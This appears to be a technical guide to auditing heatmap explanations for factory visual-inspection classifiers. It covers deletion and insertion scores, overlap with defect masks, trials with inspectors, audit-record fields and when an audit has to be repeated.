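A cleaner image can hide a defect. Suppose a scratch covers 1% of the pixels and changes each by 0.5. It adds 0.01 × 0.5² = 0.0025 to the average squared difference per pixel. Camera noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 in both the new photograph and the stored training image adds 2 × 0.05² = 0.005, twice as much, because it affects every pixel. A good part then scores 0.005 and a scratched one 0.0075, so a threshold of 0.006 separates them. Now suppose new software averages 16 pixels into one, which cuts the noise variance in the new photograph to a sixteenth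 but leaves the stored training images unchanged. The scratched part now scores about 0.0052, which is below the threshold, so it passes.

The score of PatchCore, a more sophisticated detector that compares features from a pretrained network instead of raw pixels, also fell, from 0.92 to 0.85. Blurring the input, so that neither detector could use the finest detail, raised the scores after the software change to 0.93 for D2Neighbors and 0.96 for PatchCore. The blur didn't lower the scores before the change, though it could be a poor choice for a product with hairline cracks.

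Kauffmann and colleagues simulated the software change and used only the five categories on which D2Neighbors had done well. A factory could probably recover some of the loss by resetting the threshold, but only if somebody noticed that the scores had dropped. Their experiment still suggests that reviewers could easily extend the feature review by processing the same test photographs with slightly different resizing, compression and sharpening, and counting the missed defects each time.

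An earlier study, *The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection* (2020), compared heatmaps with the outlines of real defects to measure how much each detector relied on features other than the defect. Every detector did so in at least some cases, though in different ways. Combining several detectors reduced this reliance.

### Overlap with defect masks and the choice of threshold

To compare a heatmap with a defect mask, an auditor usually applies a threshold, so that every pixel counts as either highlighted or not, and calculates the intersection over union (IoU) of the two areas. The threshold can decide the result before the heatmap's accuracy comes into it. If the highlighted area covers a share $h$ of the image and the defect covers a share $d$, the best possible score is:

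$$\mathrm{IoU}_{\max} = \frac{\min(h,d)}{\max(h,d)}$$

Suppose a defect covers 5% of the image. If half the image counts as highlighted, even a heatmap that ranks every defect pixel first can't score above 0.05/0.50 = 0.10. The table shows this limit for several thresholds, along with the approximate score for highlighting the same number of pixels at random.

| Share of image highlighted | Best possible IoU | IoU at random |
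|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| 20% | 0.25 | 0.04 |
| 10% | 0.50 | 0.03 |
| 5% | 1.00 | 0.03 |
| 1% | 0.20 | 0.01 |

ViT-Tiny's heatmaps had the best overlap (0.244) and the worst deletion score (0.770) that Jia and colleagues measured on the MVTec photographs. An overlap of 0.244 could be close to the maximum possible or far below it, depending on the threshold and the size of the defects. The deletion score is only weak evidence that the network ignored the defects, because the fill that replaced the deleted pixels probably accounts for some of the score.

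Another common rule highlights every pixel above half the heatmap's maximum value, so the highlighted area depends on the heatmap's shape. A smooth Grad-CAM blob might cover 30% of the image and a speckled gradient map 1%, so comparing their scores partly measures this difference in area. Highlighting as many pixels as the mask contains is a fairer way to compare explainers, and it makes a score of 1 attainable for every image. To judge what an inspector will see, the auditor should use the colour scale of the actual display.

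The heatmap's grid also limits the IoU. If a two-pixel-wide crack runs straight through a 32-by-32-pixel cell, highlighting exactly that cell gives an IoU of 64/1,024, or about 0.06.

Some measures need no threshold. The pointing game counts how often the brightest pixel falls inside the mask, and relevance mass is the share of the heatmap's total importance that falls inside it. For both, the chance level is roughly the share of the image that the defect covers. A relevance mass of 18% is therefore good if the defect covers 5% of the image but no better than chance if it covers 18%. Masks can also be inexact, because two people may outline a faint stain differently, and a missing component has no pixels of its own.

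### Training that improves overlap

A supplier whose heatmaps miss the defects may retrain the network so that the heatmaps land in the right place. Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026), in *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, examined whether better-placed heatmaps also more accurately show what the network relies on. Using 3,064 brain scans from 233 patients with three types of tumour, they trained one ResNet-50 network normally and another with an added penalty that encourages the Grad-CAM heatmap to flip or crop with the scan. The training didn't use tumour masks, so the improved overlap between heatmaps and tumours was a side effect.

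| Measure | Normal training | Training with the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Classification accuracy | 93.6% | 94.9% |
| Brightest pixel inside the tumour | 27.2% | 36.0% |
| Relevance mass inside the tumour | 11.2% | 18.0% |
| Insertion score (higher is better) | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| Deletion score (lower is better) | 0.36 | 0.41 |

Both overlap measures improved, while insertion got slightly better and deletion slightly worse. A third faithfulness measure, which removes whole regions instead of pixels, stayed at 0.57. The deletion and insertion scores varied by about 0.07 between the five groups of patients, so the differences of 0.05 are too small to show a change in either direction. The study used only one explainer and one training seed. It supports Akter and colleagues' modest conclusion that a gain in overlap isn't evidence of a gain in faithfulness, and that a paper or supplier should report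 the two separately.

Their results for pituitary tumours show a pattern that an auditor should investigate. With normal training, the network classified about 95% of these scans correctly and the heatmaps had an excellent deletion score of 0.07, yet the brightest pixel was inside the tumour only 7% of the time. A heatmap that exposed a shortcut would show this combination of good faithfulness and poor overlap, and Akter and colleagues cite earlier work in which a network could predict the tumour type in this dataset from information outside the tumour. But the insertion score was only 0.43, so the deletion score may be low because the network loses confidence in "pituitary" whenever much of the scan is missing. A random control would help to distinguish the two explanations.

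If a supplier does train with defect masks, the training may have taught the network to use the defects, or it may only have moved the heatmap's bright areas. Covering the outlined defects, as in the feature review, directly tests whether the network uses them.

### A Bosch measure for coating defects

At Bosch, Forcher, Menold and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of Explainable AI methods for Classification Tasks in Visual Inspection*, developed a measure that uses no masks. Their network looks for coating failures on cylindrical fuel-injection parts and distinguishes good parts from four types of failure. The program changes the image by a tiny step in the direction that the heatmap says should lower the confidence, and calculates:

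$$M_s = \frac{1}{\alpha}\left(1 - \frac{f_c(x_p)}{f_c(x_t)}\right)$$

Here $f_c$ is the confidence in class $c$, $x_t$ is the original image, $x_p$ is the altered one and $\alpha$ is the size of the step relative to the image, set to 0.00001. Dividing by the plain gradient's result gives the plain gradient a score of 1. Two other scores measure noise (how similar the heatmap is to a blurred copy of itself) and speed.

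| Explainer | Sensitivity | Noise | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 1.000 | 0.668 | 1.000 |
| Deconvolutional network | −0.050 | 0.358 | 0.586 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.000 | 0.880 | 0.549 |

Forcher and colleagues rejected the deconvolutional network and found the other two useful because both highlighted the problem areas. But Guided Backpropagation scored zero on sensitivity, their own measure of correctness. Its advantages were a smooth heatmap and bright areas in the right places, so this is another case of using localisation as a substitute for faithfulness. It is also the explainer whose heatmaps hardly changed when researchers randomised a network's weights.

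The measure is quick and avoids the problem of fills, because the altered image is almost identical to the original. For the same reason, it can't show what would happen if the defect were absent. The plain gradient also gets the best score by definition, and Forcher and colleagues note that the score applies only to gradient-based explainers and not to methods such as Grad-CAM. An auditor could use it to catch faults in a gradient method, but would still need deletion scores.

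### What experiments with inspectors have found

The best evidence that a heatmap can help inspectors comes from the Siemens experiment in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration*. In 2021, workers at a factory in Zug, Switzerland, judged 200 photographs of circuit boards, 28 of them defective, within 35 minutes. All the workers saw the system's quality score and a picture of a faultless board, and a random half also saw a heatmap. After exclusions, mostly of workers who ran out of time, 22 remained in the group without the heatmap and 26 in the group with it.

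| | Score only | Score and heatmap | System alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 95.6% |
| Defects found | 82.0% | 93.0% | 92.9% |
| Wrong system decisions overruled | 86.4% | 96.9% | – |

The heatmap raised the workers' balanced accuracy, the average of their success rates on good and on defective boards, by 7.7 percentage points (95% interval 3.3 to 12.0). This is a large effect for experienced people doing a realistic task. They took about five seconds per board with or without the heatmap.

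The last column shows that workers with only the score did worse than the system would have done without them, mainly because they overruled it when it was right. Workers with the heatmap roughly matched the system. According to the paper's supplement, the system was wrong on only five of the 200 boards, so the figures for its wrong decisions rest on very few cases. Workers left about 15 errors uncorrected in 110 judgements without the heatmap and 4 in 130 with it.

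The heatmap was also unlike most others in this audit. The system compared each board with images of faultless boards, and the heatmap showed where they differed. The heatmap was designed to mark likely defects, so the experiment is good evidence that showing inspectors where to look helps them, but it doesn't show that they benefit from a faithful explanation of a classifier.

A second experiment in the same paper did use Grad-CAM, with 113 radiologists looking for lung lesions in X-rays. The heatmap raised balanced accuracy from 79.1% to 83.8%. But the radiologists who saw it overruled 50.8% of the system's wrong answers, compared with 57.7% for those who didn't. That difference again comes from five images and may be due to chance, but its direction is what one would expect if a heatmap made wrong answers more convincing.

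*The benefits and costs of explainable artificial intelligence in visual quality control* (Müller, Reindel and Stadtfeld, 2023) tested what happens when the highlight is wrong. Participants had up to five seconds to look for a faulty bar in a picture of 81 chocolate bars. Before each picture, a simulated system announced whether the chocolate was faulty. In half of the experiment, a red box also marked the supposed fault. In some pictures, the announcement was correct but the box surrounded an intact bar instead of the faulty one. The table shows the error rates from the second of two experiments, which was better controlled and had 30 participants.

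| Situation | Announcement only | Announcement and box |
|---|---|---|
| Fault present, box in the right place | 32.7% | 1.9% |
| Fault present, box in the wrong place | 29.3% | 54.1% |
| Fault present, system missed it (no box) | 43.1% | 50.9% |
| No fault, false alarm | 9.5% | 6.7% |

A correctly placed box nearly eliminated errors, while a misplaced one almost doubled them. The differences in the bottom two rows were not statistically significant. Eye tracking showed that participants made more errors with a misplaced box because they spent less time searching the rest of the picture (1.6 seconds instead of 2.6) and looked at the real fault less often (in 54% of cases instead of 75%). Many seem to have checked the box, found an intact bar and concluded that the system was mistaken, although its announcement had been correct.

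Averaged over all pictures, the box still cut the error rate from 24.3% to 12.5%. Reporting only this average would have hidden the harm. Müller and colleagues recruited from a university's participant pool, not a factory, and used boxes instead of heatmaps, so the size of the effect may differ on a real line. They cite similar findings from mammography and luggage screening, where people found more of the marked targets but missed more of the unmarked ones, and the most effective markings carried the greatest risk.

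The medical literature is much larger, and its results are also mixed. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a 2026 review, found that people did better with AI than without it in most of the studies that compared the two. But showing explanations and uncertainty had both positive and negative effects.

### A minimal trial for a factory

A factory can test whether its heatmaps help inspectors by running a trial with four conditions: no aid, the system's decision only, the decision with its heatmap, and the decision with a deliberately wrong heatmap. Comparing the first two conditions shows the effect of the decision. Comparing the second with the third shows what the heatmap adds, and with the fourth, how much harm a wrong one does.

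The auditor can make a wrong heatmap by moving the bright area to a defect-free area of the same photograph, keeping its size and colours. Wrong heatmaps should be a minority, mixed in with the real ones, because inspectors would soon learn to ignore a display that was always wrong. Mixing them also means the trial needs only three sessions per inspector. The auditor divides the photographs into three comparable sets and rotates them, so that each inspector sees every part once and each part appears in every session type.

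With 12 inspectors, each session could contain 100 parts, 30 of them defective. In the heatmap session, 10 of the defective parts would carry a wrong heatmap, so the inspectors would make 120 judgements of such parts. If the miss rate rose from 30% to 54%, roughly as it did with the chocolate bars, the estimated increase would be 24 percentage points, give or take 12. With four inspectors, the margin would be 21 points, and the increase would be barely distinguishable from zero. Both margins assume independent judgements. Inspectors differ in how far they trust a display, so the auditor should calculate the interval over inspectors, which will probably make it wider.

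The photographs should include some of the system's false rejects and missed defects as a separate group. The auditor should use parts whose condition is already known, so that no customer receives a product that someone judged with a false heatmap. The auditor should tell inspectors beforehand that the system can make mistakes, as the Siemens workers were told, and afterwards that some heatmaps were altered. Defects will be far more common in the trial than on the line, where people who rarely see one may search less carefully. The miss rates are therefore more useful for comparing conditions than for predicting how many defects will get past inspection on the line.

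The results become more informative when the auditor combines them with the localisation figures. If a share $m$ of heatmaps is misplaced, the expected miss rate for the defects that the system detects is:

$$\text{missed} = (1-m)\,a + m\,b$$

Here $a$ is the miss rate with a well-placed heatmap and $b$ the miss rate with a misplaced one. With the chocolate figures of 1.9% and 54.1%, a system that misplaces 5% of its heatmaps would have a miss rate of 4.5%, far below the rate of about 30% without any highlight. If it misplaced 60% of them, the miss rate would be 33%, and inspectors would do slightly better without the heatmap. This is only a rough guide, because real inspectors would probably trust the heatmaps less if they were misplaced that often.

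The share of misplaced heatmaps can vary greatly between defect types. A heatmap with a coarse grid might locate dents reliably but almost never locate hairline cracks. The factory could then hide the heatmap whenever the system predicts a crack. It could also ask inspectors to enter a first judgement before they see the heatmap. This would keep the heatmap from influencing where they first look, but it would use up some of the time the heatmap was meant to save.

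## Writing the audit record and keeping it current

The audit record combines the scores, baselines, feature review and any results from a trial with inspectors in one document, so that an engineer who joins the factory two years later can find out why the heatmap is or isn't on the screen and can repeat the test. Because the record covers one version of one system, it also needs a rule for when it stops being valid.

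### The fields of the record

| Field | What to enter | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Claim and use | The claim from the plan, and who relies on the heatmap for what | A score that is enough for one use may be irrelevant to another |
| System version | Network design, checksum of the weights file, and every preprocessing step | A retrained network or a new resizing method makes it a different system |
| Explainer | Method, software version, layer, target class and colour scale | Another layer or class gives a different heatmap |
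| Test images | Lots, dates, number per class, selection rule, and each exclusion with its reason | Readers can check for training images and for convenient omissions |
| Protocol | Both fills as numbers, step size, tracked output, tie-breaking rule and all seeds | Each of these can change the score |
| Scores | Deletion and insertion with 95% intervals, overall and by class | An average can hide a defect type on which the heatmap fails |
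| Baselines | Random order and a model-agnostic explainer, on the same images with the same fills | A score has no fixed meaning without them |
| Feature review | Reviewers, number of images, and features that kept recurring | A faithful heatmap may reveal a shortcut |
| Known failures | Conditions that produce blank, fixed or misplaced heatmaps | Inspectors and engineers need to know when to ignore the display |
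| Verdict | Pass or fail on each criterion, and the uses that remain acceptable | "Mostly good" leaves each reader to decide |
| Approver | Name, role, date and expiry date | Somebody has to answer for keeping the heatmap on the screen |

A version number does not reliably identify a model, because a supplier can replace the weights and keep the number. A checksum is a short code that a program calculates from a file, and in practice any change to the file changes the code.

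*Explainability Fact Sheets* (Sokol and Flach, 2019) recommends stating whether an entry describes an algorithm in theory or an actual implementation. The audit record should describe the implementation, since two implementations of Grad-CAM can produce different heatmaps.

An auditor who skips a step should write "not done" in its field instead of leaving it empty. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a format for reporting AI evaluations, allows partly completed cards. That makes sense for a public collection, where some information is better than none, but an audit should not pass if the random control is missing.

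The approver should be someone who can have the heatmap taken off the screen and who didn't do the scoring.

### A completed record for DenseNet121

Jia and colleagues published enough detail about DenseNet121 to fill in most of an audit record. They audited trained networks, not a production line, so the intended use below is an assumption. The pass criteria are the illustrative ones from the bracket plan.

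| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim and use | The Grad-CAM heatmap finds the pixels that the classification depends on. Engineers would use it to check the classifier. |
| System version | DenseNet121 with 6,956,809 parameters, training seed 42, 28 epochs. Nearest-neighbour resizing to 64 × 64 pixels. Checksum not given. |
| Classification | Balanced accuracy 0.912, macro-F1 0.844 |
| Explainer | Grad-CAM at the last dense block, for the raw score of the predicted class. Each heatmap rescaled to run from 0 to 1. |
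| Test images | 198 labelled WM-811K maps, 22 per class, from lots kept out of training. The 638,507 unlabelled maps were not eligible. Lot list not given. |
| Protocol | Confidence in the predicted class, 20 steps. Main fill zero; second fill a Gaussian blur of 3 pixels. Tie-breaking rule not given. |
| Scores, zero fill | Deletion 0.544 (95% interval about 0.50 to 0.58), insertion 0.501 |
| Score, blur fill | Deletion 0.681 |
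| Random order, zero fill | Deletion 0.508, insertion 0.494. Not done with blur. |
| RISE, zero fill | Deletion 0.130, insertion 0.823. Not done with blur. |
| Deletion by class, average of three training seeds | None 0.873, Loc 0.745, Edge-Loc 0.712, Edge-Ring 0.641, Center 0.476, Scratch 0.428, Donut 0.384, Random pattern 0.318, Near-full 0.151 |
| Feature review | Not done. Average rank correlation between heatmap and failed dies: 0.015. |
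| Known failures | Blank heatmaps, mainly for None. For most classes, a bright area in a lower corner that doesn't follow the defect. |
| Verdict | **Fail.** The heatmap does not support a claim of faithfulness. |
| Approver | None, because this is a retrospective example |

The criteria require the heatmap to beat random order by at least 0.10 with both fills. With the zero fill, it needed a deletion score of 0.408 or lower but scored 0.544, slightly worse than random order. The interval is approximate because it is based on the spread of scores from all three DenseNet121 networks and treats the images as independent, but its lower end is still well above 0.408.

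The blur score of 0.681 has no random control, but this doesn't affect the verdict, since failing with one fill is enough. The explainer is probably the cause of the failure, because RISE scored much better. The verdict doesn't apply to the classifier, which may still be good enough to use without a heatmap.

If the heatmap has to stay on the screen until the next software update, the inspector could see this notice beside it:

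> Do not use the colours to find the defect or judge the decision: in tests they did no better than chance.

The notice begins with an instruction and gives the reason in words an inspector can understand without training. A warning such as "Heatmaps may be inaccurate" would apply to almost any system and wouldn't tell the inspector what to do. A notice is still a poor substitute for removing the heatmap, because a bright area may draw the eye even when people know it is unreliable.

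### What precise reporting catches

Jia and colleagues report scores for each seed, list their settings and publish their code, so a reader can find several inconsistencies in the paper. None of them overturns the main results, but each would need a correction or a note in an audit record.

Swin-Tiny's deletion score with a zero fill is 0.440 in the fill comparison and 0.432 in the comparison with RISE, although both tables are supposed to show one trained network. The per-seed results show that 0.440 is the seed-7 network's score and 0.432 is the average over three seeds, so the RISE table compares an average with single-network scores. The 0.008 gap hardly matters next to RISE's 0.096, but it would matter if a heatmap were close to the pass mark. The random-control table is described as using seed 42 throughout, but Swin-Tiny's seed-42 network never trained properly, and the score in the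 table matches seed 7. Writing the seed next to every score would prevent both problems.

The abstract gives an effect size above 1.1 for ViT-Tiny's lead over the other three networks. The measure is Cohen's d, which divides the difference between two averages by the typical spread of the individual scores. For Swin-Tiny, both networks' scores have a standard deviation of 0.233, so:

$$d = \frac{0.432 - 0.211}{0.233} \approx 0.95$$

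The paper's results section also gives 0.95. The effect is still large by the usual convention, but the abstract's figure holds only for the two convolutional networks, whose effect sizes are 1.13 and 1.21.

The failed Swin-Tiny run shows how disclosure helps. Training with seed 42 stopped at epoch 21, and Jia and colleagues replaced that network with one from seed 7, which reached a balanced accuracy of 80.9%. They report the replacement in the main text and give the details in the supplement, so readers can see that one of four Swin-Tiny runs failed and that the published averages cover only successful runs. Without this disclosure, an engineer might have assumed that Swin-Tiny always trains reliably on wafer maps. Four runs are too few to estimate the failure rate, whose 95% interval runs from about 1% to 81%.

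The fourth inconsistency is in the MVTec experiment and could be more serious. The dataset has 1,258 photographs of defects, and 15% of each class was supposed to go into the test set. That would put about 189 of them in the test set, but the paper reports scores for 200. Either the split differed from the description, or at least 11 of the 200 were duplicates or came from outside the test set.

If only 11 of the 200 images were training images, the effect would be small. Even if their deletion scores differed from the rest by 0.5, the average would shift by less than 0.03. But if a program drew the 200 from all the defective photographs, about 70% would be training images, and the scores would no longer measure how the heatmaps perform on new parts. A list of image file names in the record would show how many were training images.

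Readers can also use the settings table to check the overlap scores from the same experiment. The table lists the threshold as the 50th percentile, so about half of each image counts as highlighted. The overlap can therefore be at most twice the share of the image that the defect covers. ViT-Tiny's average of 0.244 is possible only if defects cover at least 12% of the image on average, which anyone can measure from the public masks. If they cover less, the listed threshold or the scores are wrong.

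### What existing formats leave out

A factory can borrow from several existing templates for documenting AI systems, of which the model card is the best known. Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) proposed it in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* as a one- or two-page record of a model's version, intended use, test data, performance and limits. They ask for results broken down by group, instrument and environment, which in a factory would be defect type, camera and lighting. They say almost nothing about explanations, and mention saliency maps (the research term for heatmaps of this kind) only as an example of an optional extra. A complete model card for DenseNet121 could therefore report its good accuracy and include an attractive heatmap without revealing that the heatmap had failed.

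In *Saliency Cards*, Boggust, Suresh and colleagues (2022) document the explainer instead. Their card has ten attributes, such as whether the method gives the same result each time, how much its settings matter and whether its heatmaps respond to changes in the model. They interviewed nine people, eight of whom had used such methods and had chosen them partly for their popularity. One interview concerned Integrated Gradients, which compares an image with a reference that is often all black. In an X-ray, a black area can be the fracture itself, and the method would then treat the fracture as unimportant. The same risk exists in industrial inspection.

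A saliency card helps an engineer choose an explainer, but its results come from other people's models and data. An engineer could learn from the Grad-CAM card that the method's heatmaps change when the model's weights change, and still not know that Grad-CAM performs at chance on this DenseNet121.

Sokol and Flach's proposed fact sheets are broader, with 36 properties grouped into function, operation, usability, safety and validation. They cover whether explanations of the same image agree between training runs, and whether anyone validated the method in a setting like the intended one. They also cover how much an explanation reveals about the model, which may matter to a supplier whose network is a trade secret. But the template describes a method in general and has no fields for fills, a random control or a verdict on one installed system.

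*Evaluation Cards for XAI Metrics* documents the test itself, including how an explainer could get a good score without being faithful. The card has no field for whether higher or lower scores are better, and its filled-in example for the deletion score treats high as good. The example warns that an explainer could achieve a "high" score by choosing pixels whose removal confuses the model, and that a redundant feature could make the score "artificially low". But under Petsiuk and colleagues' definition, lower is better, and a redundant feature would keep the score high. An audit record should therefore put "lower is better" next to the deletion score.

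*Evaluating Explainability* (Lago, Zamzmi and colleagues, 2025), from the US Food and Drug Administration, describes the closest match to an audit record, a card for a medical device's explanation feature. The card's descriptive part covers the method, software, users, task, model and known failure cases. Its quantitative part covers consistency under small image changes, overlap with the real finding (called plausibility), faithfulness and usefulness to the doctor. The paper leaves pass marks to each application, and none of its faithfulness tests includes a random order for comparison.

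Lago and colleagues also require an explainer to pass tests of consistency, overlap and faithfulness before experts assess how useful its heatmaps are. This order saves the experts' time when the heatmaps are meant to guide a doctor or an inspector. It would be a mistake when approving a classifier, because faithful heatmaps of the bracket classifier would fail the overlap test, and the experts who could recognise the clamp would never see them. Lago and colleagues describe a very similar case, in which a heatmap correctly shows that a flawed classifier relies on patient information in the background.

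Clinical researchers have also produced a checklist for evaluating AI explanations in clinical decision support, *Clinician-informed XAI evaluation checklist with metrics (CLIX-M)* (Brankovic, Cook and colleagues, 2025). According to *A generative AI multi-agent framework with integrated XAI governance for cancer diagnostics* (2026), the checklist has 14 items on clinical, machine-learning and decision attributes, and its developers call it a first step that still needs testing in practice. A factory would have to replace the clinical items with its own.

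A practical arrangement is to keep a model card for the classifier and attach the audit record to it. Both can then go into any technical file that the law requires.

### Selective reporting and the dated plan

A complete record can still mislead if its author ran many tests and reported only the best one. In the DenseNet121 results, changing only the choice of images lowers the average deletion score from 0.525 over all nine classes to 0.28 over Near-full, Random and Donut, with the same networks and heatmaps. A random control on the same images would probably reveal this selection, because the network is likely to lose confidence quickly on those classes whatever the order of deletion.

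The choice of fill offers similar freedom. In the breast MRI study by Poolpol and colleagues, where lower scores are better, Gradient Attention Rollout scored 0.346 and Grad-CAM 0.347 with a black fill. With the darkest value in each scan as the fill, Grad-CAM led with 0.323 against 0.327, and with attention masking they tied at 0.336. Over only the first 30% of the removal, also with attention masking, Gradient Attention Rollout led with 0.110 against 0.117. All these gaps are well within the uncertainty, but a supplier of either method could truthfully report a test in which it came first. Publishing the whole table, as Poolpol and colleagues did, shows that neither method has a real lead.

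Luck adds to the problem. Suppose a heatmap is no better than random order, and each test has a 2.5% chance of wrongly showing that it is. With four fills, two scores and three selections of images, there are 24 tests, and the chance of at least one false success is:

$$1 - 0.975^{24} \approx 46\%$$

The tests share images and a network, so they aren't independent and the true chance is lower. It is still much higher than the 2.5% a reader would assume after seeing only the successful test.

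A dated audit plan limits this if others can confirm that it predates the results. The auditor can save the plan as a file, calculate its checksum and send both to someone outside the audit, such as the customer or the quality department. The scoring program should log every run, including those that crash, and the record should give the number of runs. If the auditor has to depart from the plan, for example because a camera fault ruined one lot, the record should give the date, the reason and, where possible, the result with and without the change.

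A plan can't prevent someone from privately testing every fill and then writing the plan to use the one that scored best. Using parts made after the plan's date helps, because nobody can have scored those photographs in advance. Tests on older parts might still show which fill gives the best scores, which is another reason to justify each fill in the plan.

Example images also need a selection rule. In their main panel, Jia and colleagues show one heatmap per class, for the image that ResNet18+CBAM classified correctly with the highest confidence. This rule prevents them from choosing attractive heatmaps, but it favours easy images. An audit record could instead show a few images drawn at random with a saved seed, followed by the heatmaps with the worst scores.

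### When to repeat the audit

| Change | Why the old result may not hold | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining, or converting the network to a lower-precision format | The network may rely on different pixels | The full audit |
| New explainer, layer or explainer software | The heatmap may change even though the decisions don't | Heatmap scores and known failures; the RISE and random results remain valid |
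| New camera, lens or lighting | The audit never tested images like these | The full audit, on new photographs |
| Different resizing, compression or sharpening | Fine detail may appear or vanish | The original photographs through the new software, then the full audit if the scores move |
| New product, defect type or fixture | The claim doesn't cover it, and it may bring a new shortcut | Scores for the new parts and the feature review |
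| New use for the heatmap | The pass criteria may be wrong for it | A new plan, reusing any scores that still apply |

The table separates changes to the network from changes to the explainer because either one alone can alter the heatmap. *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model Method Pair*, a 2026 position paper, makes the same point about stability in its title.

Factories usually notice when a new camera reduces accuracy, but the heatmap can change even when accuracy doesn't. Lago and colleagues tested two explainers on a network that looks for lesions in mammograms, using 150 synthetic images, half of them with a lesion. When they varied the radiation dose and the rotation, accuracy stayed stable but the similarity between heatmaps fluctuated noticeably. The dose result is more relevant to a factory, because a lower dose makes an X-ray noisier, much as dimmer lighting does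 to a photograph. The rotations went up to 50 degrees, which is more than most fixtures would allow.

Settings chosen for the old images may also stop working. Boggust and colleagues warn that an explainer tuned on one dataset can give confusing results on very different data. For instance, an average-colour fill no longer matches the images' average colour after the factory changes its lamps.

A change to image compression should be reviewed as carefully as a new camera, even though it may be only a line in a software update. The resizing experiment by Kauffmann and colleagues showed that a small change in image processing can greatly increase the number of missed defects. The factory should therefore store some test photographs before any software shrinks or compresses them. Drug manufacturers already review such changes through formal change control, and other factories can add the question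 "Does this affect the heatmap?" to their software update form.

### A cheap monthly check

Some changes happen without a form. A lamp ages, a lens gets dirty or a supplier updates the software remotely. A short monthly check can catch many of these without repeating the audit:

1. **Run 50 stored photographs through the live system.** Compare the confidences and heatmaps with the saved ones. They should agree apart from rounding, and if they don't, someone has changed the network, the explainer or the preprocessing.
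2. **Photograph two reference parts, one good and one defective.** Stored photographs bypass the camera, so only a real part can reveal a change in the lens or lighting. The parts should sit in the same position each time.
3. **Score 50 recent rejected parts.** Calculate the deletion score for the heatmap and for one random order, using the main fill.
4. **Count blank heatmaps** and compare heatmaps of different parts. A rise in blanks, or heatmaps that all start to look alike, is a warning even if the average score holds up.

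The scoring step takes 50 × 2 × 20 = 2,000 queries, or a little over three minutes at ten queries a second.

The alarm limit should allow for chance. Suppose the heatmap beat random order by 0.26 in the audit, and this difference has a standard deviation of 0.3 between parts. With 50 parts, the standard error of the average is:

$$\frac{0.3}{\sqrt{50}} \approx 0.042$$

A limit of two standard errors below the audited value would produce a false alarm in roughly one month in 40, which gives about a one-in-four chance of at least one false alarm in a year. With three standard errors, that chance falls to under 2% a year, and the alarm goes off when the difference drops below about 0.13. The auditor should take the standard deviation from the audit's own results. If the parts come from only a few lots, the limit needs to be further below the audited value.

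The check is too small to justify renewing a pass or to reveal a problem with a rare defect. If it raises an alarm, the factory should look for the cause and, if the system has changed, repeat the relevant parts of the audit. Until then, the factory should hide the heatmap. Inspection can continue without it as long as the classifier still passes its accuracy checks.

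## Using the audit within quality assurance

Factories used quality assurance long before neural networks, and its accuracy checks allow inspection to continue without a heatmap. Quality assurance methods test the accept-or-reject decision thoroughly, and an explanation audit can borrow from several of them. Whether a factory needs the audit as well depends on what those methods leave untested.

### How factories test accept-or-reject inspection

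Quality engineers treat an inspection station as a measuring instrument. In a measurement systems analysis, they estimate how much of the variation in its results comes from the instrument rather than the parts. Levinson (2021) explains that IATF 16949, the car industry's quality standard, requires this analysis for every type of inspection system in the control plan, the document that lists a product's checks. The clause doesn't mention accept-or-reject inspection, but it doesn't exclude it, so it covers a camera that rejects brackets.

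For accept-or-reject decisions, engineers use attribute agreement analysis. According to Minitab's *What is an attribute agreement analysis (also called attribute gage R&R study)?*, it measures how well several appraisers' ratings agree and how likely the system is to misclassify a part. The appraisers rate the same parts more than once, and the engineer compares the ratings with each other and with each part's known condition. Fabrico, a maintenance-software company, gives a common minimum of 30 parts, three appraisers and two trials, or 180 decisions in total. It recommends including borderline parts, where inspection systems usually fail.

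Appraisers who guess will still agree on some parts, so engineers report Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

Here $P_o$ is the observed share of matching decisions and $P_e$ is the share expected by chance. In an example from Quality Magazine, inspectors agreed 74.3% of the time, but kappa was 0.356. Chance alone would therefore have produced about 60% agreement. Fabrico describes a kappa above 0.75 as generally good and one below 0.40 as poor. It also reports that many automotive and medical customers require at least 0.90 for critical characteristics.

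Kappa doesn't distinguish between the two kinds of error, so engineers also report the miss rate (the share of defective parts that the system accepts) and the false-reject rate (the share of good parts that it rejects). A presentation from the statistics-software company JMP (2022) multiplies the miss rate by the share of parts that are defective to get the escape rate. If 2% of brackets are defective and the system misses 5% of those, the escape rate is one bracket in 1,000.

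A camera system fits this scheme if the engineer treats each station as an appraiser. Suppose the factory takes 15 scratched and 15 good brackets and photographs each one twice at three stations, one of which has the dark clamp in view. The classifier that relies on the clamp rejects all 30 brackets at that station and accepts all 30 at the other two. Its repeatability is perfect, but it classifies only half of the brackets correctly at each station, as chance would produce, so kappa is zero. An ordinary attribute study would therefore expose this shortcut without a heatmap.

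If the factory instead used stored photographs in which every scratched bracket came from the clamp station and every good one came from elsewhere, the same classifier would make no errors and kappa would be 1.

### Which audit results have a counterpart

| Quality assurance | Closest part of the audit | Where the comparison breaks down |
|---|---|---|
| Repeatability | Stability | A heatmap that never changes scores perfectly |
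| Agreement between appraisers | Comparison of two explainers | Two explainers can agree and both be unfaithful |
| Agreement with the known condition | Localisation against defect masks | The mask marks the defect, which the model may not have used |
| Chance correction in kappa | Random control | The chance level depends on the network and the fill |
| Miss and false-reject rates | The accuracy test before anyone scores a heatmap | None, because the two tests are the same |
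| No counterpart | Faithfulness | No part comes with a known correct heatmap |

Stability in a heatmap audit corresponds most closely to repeatability in measurement. A calliper stuck at 5.00 mm has perfect repeatability, and an engineer discovers the fault by measuring parts of different sizes. An auditor can check an explainer for the same fault by comparing heatmaps of different parts. Repeatability also means less for software than for people, because a network with fixed weights will normally give the same answer for the same file. The engineer therefore has to take the part out of its fixture, put it back and photograph it again. The auditor can then compute heatmaps for both photographs with almost no extra work.

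Faithfulness has no counterpart in quality assurance, which depends on reference parts. An engineer can keep a scratched bracket and check every month that the system rejects it. But the classifier's true reasons aren't known for any part, so the auditor has to estimate them by altering the image. A faithfulness score therefore can't be added as another row in an attribute study, and needs its own protocol and pass mark.

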